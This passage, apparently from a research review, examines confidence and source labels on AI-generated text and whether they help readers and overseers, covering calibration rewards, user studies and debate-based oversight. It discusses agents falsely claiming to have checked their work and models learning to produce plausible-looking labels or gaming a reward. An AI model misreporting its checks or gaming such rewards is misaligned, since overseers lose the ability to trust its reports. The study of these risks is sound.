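A model can also learn to attach a confidence score to each sentence. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It, to write a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a long answer. During training, another model checked each sentence against evidence and gave it a factuality score. After rescaling both scores to run from 0 to 1, the core of the reward was:

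f × log(c) + (1 − f) × log(1 − c)

Here f is the factuality score and c is the model's confidence. If a sentence is false (f = 0), a confidence of 0.6 gives a reward of log(0.4), or about −0.9, while a confidence of 0.9 gives log(0.1), or about −2.3. The penalty grows quickly as the model's confidence in a false sentence rises. For any value of f, the reward is highest when c equals f, so the model can't gain by overstating or understating its confidence.

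Zhang and colleagues chose reinforcement learning partly because standard supervised training treats each score as a word to predict. If the right score is 8, supervised training doesn't inherently penalize a 1 more than a 7. They also tried training the model to prefer an answer with the checker's scores over the same answer with random wrong scores. They report better calibration than earlier methods on three sets of questions, at about 20 times the speed of methods that use repeated sampling.

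This reward doesn't discourage false statements. A model that invents a date and gives it a confidence of 0 scores as well as one that gives a true date and a confidence of 10. A model could also score well by writing only obvious sentences, so Zhang and colleagues added rewards for being informative and following the format. If the checker often mistakes missing evidence for falsehood, the model will learn to give low confidence scores to obscure but true claims.

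Like any single label for a whole sentence, the score can't show which part is doubtful. Other researchers trained a model called LoGU to flag uncertain claims in words instead. Zhang and colleagues consider such flags easier for people to read than scores, but harder for programs to use.

### Reports of having checked

Agents can also label their work as checked. An agent might write "I compared the enrolment figure with the trial registry". This is a claim about the agent's own actions, so it has to be checked against the log of tool calls, because the trial report contains no evidence for or against it. NabaOS uses such a log, but Basu tested it on planted errors, so his results don't show how often agents in ordinary use falsely claim to have checked their work. In Bronder's tests, a model showed a related fault by answering without checking at all.

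Poor reality monitoring could lead a model to make false reports without intending to mislead. An agent might write early in a long session that a software test should pass, then later mistake that prediction for the test's result. Ranjan and colleagues raise a similar concern about models presenting their own inventions as facts from the user, though their word pairs can't show how often models make this kind of mistake with tool results.

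A log can show that the agent opened the registry page, but not that it compared the two figures. If the agent writes that it double-checked a subtraction, there may be no tool call to confirm this, and the reader can only redo the subtraction. The label "checked" is therefore more useful when it comes with the result, such as "the registry gives 204, the report gives 240".

### Could training teach only plausible labels?

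A reward for labels could teach a model to imitate good labelling without assessing each claim. The model might learn to put "inference" on sentences containing "therefore" and low confidence on sentences about obscure people. Many of these labels would be right, but they would be wrong in the unusual cases where a reader most needs them.

Two findings give some reason to worry about this. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) distinguishes genuine signs of uncertainty from "performed" ones, which give an appearance of hesitation. The density of performed signs was 0.114 in model-written texts, compared with 0.057 in texts by human experts and 0.058 in texts by non-experts. This finding concerns style rather than source labels, but it suggests that models readily pick up the language of caution. GenProve's results without R_sim and R_prov also show how quickly a model neglects whatever its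 reward leaves out.

The best reply is that an outside program or person can check much of the labelling, however the model produced it.

| Self-label | What an outside check can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| quotation | the words are in the named sentence | whether the model relied on that sentence |
| tool result | the log contains the call and the value | whether the agent chose a suitable tool |
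| inference | the premises exist and any arithmetic is right | how the model reached the conclusion |
| the model's training | whether other sources support the claim | whether the claim came from training |
| guess | whether any evidence can be found | whether the model had anything else to go on |
| 80% confidence | whether about 80% of such claims are true | whether 80% is right for this claim |

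Checking whether a model relied on its source is harder but may be possible. Khan and Bhuyan propose making their test part of training by planting words from the model's answer in a passage it didn't cite and penalising the model if its citation moves to that passage. Nobody has yet shown that this works. Khan and Bhuyan always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a model might learn to ignore the ends of passages.

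The reply is fairly strong for most readers even without that test. The labels that make a claim sound best supported, such as "quotation" and "tool result", are also the easiest to check because they point to a particular sentence or log entry. A system can display these labels only when they pass a check, much as INDRA's program removes quotations it can't find. Labelling a guess as a quotation would then do little to make it look better supported.

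The model could still label a guess as knowledge from its training. If it did this with claim (d), no search of the trial report would expose the mistake. Until tests show that models can tell the two apart, it would be safer to display both kinds of claim as "no source given" and use an outside search to find support for (c).

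## Do the labels help readers and overseers judge claims?

Labels help if readers who see them accept more of the correct claims or reject more of the wrong ones. Suppose a text has 100 claims, 80 of them correct. A reader who accepts them all is right about 80 but catches no errors. With labels, she might accept 68 of the correct claims and reject 10 of the 20 wrong ones. She is now right about only 78 claims, but she has caught half the errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful it is to accept a wrong claim compared with rejecting a correct one. Many studies measure trust in the model, but a rise or fall in her trust would not show how many correct claims she accepted or how many wrong ones she rejected.

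### How labels change first impressions

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied confidence labels and source labels on chatbot answers. Four of the six researchers did the work at Meta, which runs its own chatbot.

The researchers first interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29, using mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects. Everyone wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One woman thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during the interview. The participants also wanted sources, preferably with the relevant excerpt, but admitted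 they might not open them when in a hurry.

In a later survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, almost 95% said they verified answers some of the time, mostly by searching online or looking at the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods. Even so, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health questions, and 59% said the same about everyday questions.

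In the experiment, 5,151 American adults each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. The wrong plant advice, for example, was to water it every day. The screenshot showed either no indicator or one of five: a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence suggesting high or low confidence. Participants rated the answer, learned whether it was correct, and rated the chatbot again.

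People who saw a confidence indicator rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.77 out of 5 on average, and that of wrong answers 3.62. They also gave answers shown with high confidence an average of 3.77, and those shown with low confidence 3.62. The label therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct, and both effects were small.

Warren and colleagues varied confidence independently of correctness, so they did not test whether accurate labels improve judgement. Their figures do allow a rough estimate, because the effects of confidence and correctness showed no significant interaction, which suggests that they are additive. If so, labels that were always right would widen the gap between correct and wrong answers from about 0.15 points to 0.3, and labels that were always wrong would close it.

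Differences between the designs were also small. Initial trust was highest with plain confidence labels and lowest with percentages, a gap of 0.13 standard deviations. No indicator differed significantly from having no indicator. Once people learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust, while trust differed by 1.9 standard deviations between correct and incorrect answers.

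The disappearance is less damaging to the case for labels than it sounds, because someone who knows the right answer no longer needs a clue to it, and in ordinary use nobody reveals the answer. The labels' small effect before the answer was revealed is more worrying. It may be partly due to the test, since people saw a single static screenshot, could not open the sources and had no decision to make.

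Trust fell more after the reveal among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. But a label that routinely understates confidence could lead readers to reject correct claims, an effect the experiment didn't measure. People were more sceptical of the medical answers regardless of the indicator, and Warren and colleagues write that the indicators seemed less effective for those answers. However, their test of perceived accuracy found no significant interaction between topic and confidence level.

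### Do labels expose errors?

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measure judgement more directly. They call an answer's justification verifiable if it helps a rater tell whether the answer is correct. Their score divides answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is correct and whether a rater judged it rightly without the justification. It then averages the raters' accuracy with the justification across the groups:

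score = (A + B + C + D) / 4

A and B are the shares of answers that raters judge correctly in the two groups of correct answers, and C and D are the same shares in the two groups of wrong answers. A rater who accepts every answer gets 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D, for a score of 0.5, however often the model is right.

In a test with 19 undergraduates and 40 competition maths problems, the students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the justification and 80.9% with it. Each student judged eight answers under each condition, so the difference is about four judgements out of 152. That is too small to show that justifications do harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

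The remaining results come from three models acting as raters, which agreed only moderately with the students (kappa about 0.5). By their ratings, more capable models did not write more verifiable justifications. After developers trained one model, Tulu3.1-8B, towards answers that people prefer, the raters caught fewer of its wrong answers to school maths problems. In the harder of the two groups of wrong answers, the share caught fell from 72% to 60%.

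Two of the attempted remedies are relevant to labels. In one, a model rewrote the least confident answers to sound unsure. The best policy was usually to hedge every answer or none, and the score typically rose by less than 0.02. In the other, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled each claim in a factual answer as correct, incorrect or not verifiable, and the rewritten answer included notes beside the claims Claude had flagged. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09 for all three models on both sets of factual questions, while changes of style had small and inconsistent effects. Readers probably gain more from a label that adds a new check than from one that reports the model's own uncertainty. But people have not yet tried these notes, and a weaker checker would add false ones.

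The results for highlighting are less encouraging in tests with people. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged model answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Half of the answers had highlights linking the reasoning to facts in the question. The highlights made students faster and better at recognising correct answers, but more likely to accept wrong ones. In an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, which Warren and colleagues summarise, highlighting uncertain words instead made people less likely to rely on wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. The highlights seem to have made readers more inclined to accept answers in general in the first test, and to reject them in the second.

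### A claim-by-claim display for scholars

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested a display much closer to the schemes in the earlier sections. Their system splits a chatbot's answer into claims and matches them with claims and evidence from scientific papers. A side panel shows the papers' relevant claims, on teal cards if the answer includes them and on red cards if it leaves them out. Readers can also see which of the answer's claims have no match in the papers.

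The 26 participants were researchers and engineers at NASA. Each did two tasks, one with PaperTrail and one with an ordinary display that linked sentences to source passages. In both tasks they questioned the chatbot about four papers on Mars exploration, then edited a draft of about 300 words that a model had written. The measure of reliance was how little they changed:

reliance = 1 − (word edits / number of words in the longer version)

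The calculation ignores common words such as "the". A score of 1 means that the participant left the draft as it was.

| Measure | Ordinary display | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in own edits and text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

Trust fell by a moderate amount (d = 0.44), but participants did not edit more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues call this a gap between trust and behaviour, and attribute it partly to time pressure and a cluttered screen. Participants were advised to spend about 20 minutes on each task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer each new question. One participant wrote that the short time made them depend on the AI more.

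Another possible reason is that the labels were on the chatbot's answers, while the participants were editing a separate draft without labels. Someone who learned that an answer had omitted a finding still had to work out whether the draft had the same fault.

The reliance score also doesn't measure whether anyone's judgement improved. A researcher who checked every sentence and found no mistakes would score 1, and so would one who read nothing. Nobody compared the final texts with the papers to count the remaining errors. The team's offline test covered the extraction of claims but not their matching, so some of the lost trust may have been a response to bad labels. The study is reasonable evidence that a detailed display makes experts warier, but it doesn't show whether they become warier of the claims that deserve it.

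### Do readers use the evidence?

Many labels only point to evidence, so they help only if someone looks at it. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which 477 people put a question to a health chatbot that gave false information, such as that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. Some people saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check the answer, some could choose to click it, and some had no such option. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked it.

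People who chose to click may have been more doubtful from the start. Also, every answer in the experiment was false, so greater scepticism always counted as an improvement. The design can't show whether checking would have helped people keep trusting a correct answer.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, collected 368,644 exchanges from outside experiments in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied to it. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. These replies were concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five of the collected exchanges, in the tenth where such replies were most common, they made up more than 70% of the user's replies to checkable claims or recommendations.

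About 32% of the answers used phrases that invoked research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. The first figure is probably too high, because a third of the detected phrases checked in a small audit were false alarms. Correcting for those lowers it to about 21%, which is still 16 times the share with an address. Some links may have been lost when the conversations were exported. Even so, a phrase such as "according to official guidance" is a kind of source label, and most readers who saw one had no link to open.

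Users responded in much the same way whether or not the model expressed uncertainty. After an uncertain answer, the odds of checking rather than accepting it were about 10% higher, and the odds of disputing rather than accepting it were 4% higher. In technical help, users checked uncertain answers slightly more often and disputed them somewhat less often. These correlations may not reflect an effect of the uncertainty itself, because a model may sound unsure on questions that people would check anyway. The transcripts also don't record clicks on sources or searches elsewhere, so users who seemed to accept an answer may have checked it.

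### What "likely" means to a reader

Readers can misunderstand a verbal grade even when they pay attention to it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por had people read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and state the probabilities they thought the words conveyed. The answers were much closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions. The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for a chance below 10%, but the public's average estimate was 41%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014).

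Budescu, Por and colleagues also found the same drift towards the middle in 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). Even among 19 professional forecasters in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 took "likely" to mean 50% or less when the subject was avalanches, perhaps because even a 10% chance of setting one off seems high. A word's meaning therefore depends partly on how common or dangerous the event is.

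Publishing definitions of the labels helps readers less than putting the numerical range beside each label. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Union's food safety agency (EFSA), notes that giving readers the IPCC's conversion table only slightly reduced the mismatch between their interpretations and the intended meanings. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested four formats on 924 people, using ODNI's scale. One group saw the range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". A second could click to open a table, a third could hover over the word for guidance, and a control group had no guidance. Only the brackets made a substantial difference. With them, 66% of readings matched the standard on average, compared with 32% in the control group.

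A model should therefore give the percentage range each time it uses a label such as "likely". This won't work for grades such as GRADE's "moderate", which has no fixed percentage. The nearest equivalent may be a short reason beside the grade, such as "moderate: one small trial", though these experiments didn't test that.

Models that read the labels may also interpret them inconsistently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models took the same word to mean a higher probability when they believed the statement it was attached to. A model overseeing another model's work could therefore read "unlikely" differently depending on whether it believes the claim.

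### What a missing label seems to mean

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, studied what happens when only some items carry warnings. A reader may conclude that someone has checked the rest and found them sound. In two online experiments, 6,739 Americans saw true and false news headlines laid out as on Facebook. MIT News gives the results for willingness to share false stories:

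| Labels shown | False stories with a warning | False stories without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.8% |
| Warnings on some false stories | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Warnings, plus "verified" tags on some true stories | 13.7% | 26.9% |

The warnings worked on the false stories that carried them, but people became more willing to share the false stories without warnings. Adding tags to true stories removed this side effect, presumably because people then took a missing label to mean that nobody had checked the story.

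Labelling some claims doesn't always affect how readers judge the unlabelled ones. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2020) found that "Disputed" and "Rated false" tags did not change how accurate people thought untagged headlines were. This side effect is probably small, and may depend on how many items carry labels and what readers believe about the checking.

There is less evidence about labels within a single text. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) presents a tool that highlights fallacious passages on web pages. One participant in its trial remarked that people might assume the unhighlighted text was fine, though this is a single comment rather than a measured effect. The risk may well be greater in a model's answer than in a news feed, since readers know that one program has processed the whole text. INDRA's untagged sentences carry this risk. A visible "not checked"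 label would be safer but would make the page busier.

### Verified quotations in debate

Overseers often have to judge claims made by someone who knows more than they do. Researchers have studied this problem with debates about a short story that the judge can't read in full. Two debaters argue for different answers to a question about the story and may quote from it. The judge sees which quotations are genuine.

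*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used models as debaters. A program searched the story the questions were about for each quotation the debaters gave, and marked the quotation as verified or unverified. Human judges were right 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

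These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the marks. The consultant in the 2023 study could quote the story too, so the ten-point gap mainly reflects the presence of an opponent. The gains in the 2024 study come from the quotations, marks and arguments together.

The check stops a debater from inventing evidence by confirming that the quoted words are in the text, but it can't show whether a quotation is relevant or has been cut misleadingly. Suppose a fuller trial report contained the sentence "No patient had a stroke in the first week". A debater defending claim (d) could quote "No patient had a stroke", and the program would correctly mark it as verified. An opponent could then quote the rest of the sentence. A reader of an ordinary model answer has no opponent to supply the missing words, so the mark could make the misleading claim more convincing.

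In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with models as judges. Debate generally did better than a consultant assigned a side at random. It also did better than letting the judge answer alone on reading tasks where only the debaters had the text, since their quotations gave the judge evidence it otherwise lacked. Compared with the judge alone, results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge already had the whole problem but still had to work out which argument was sound.
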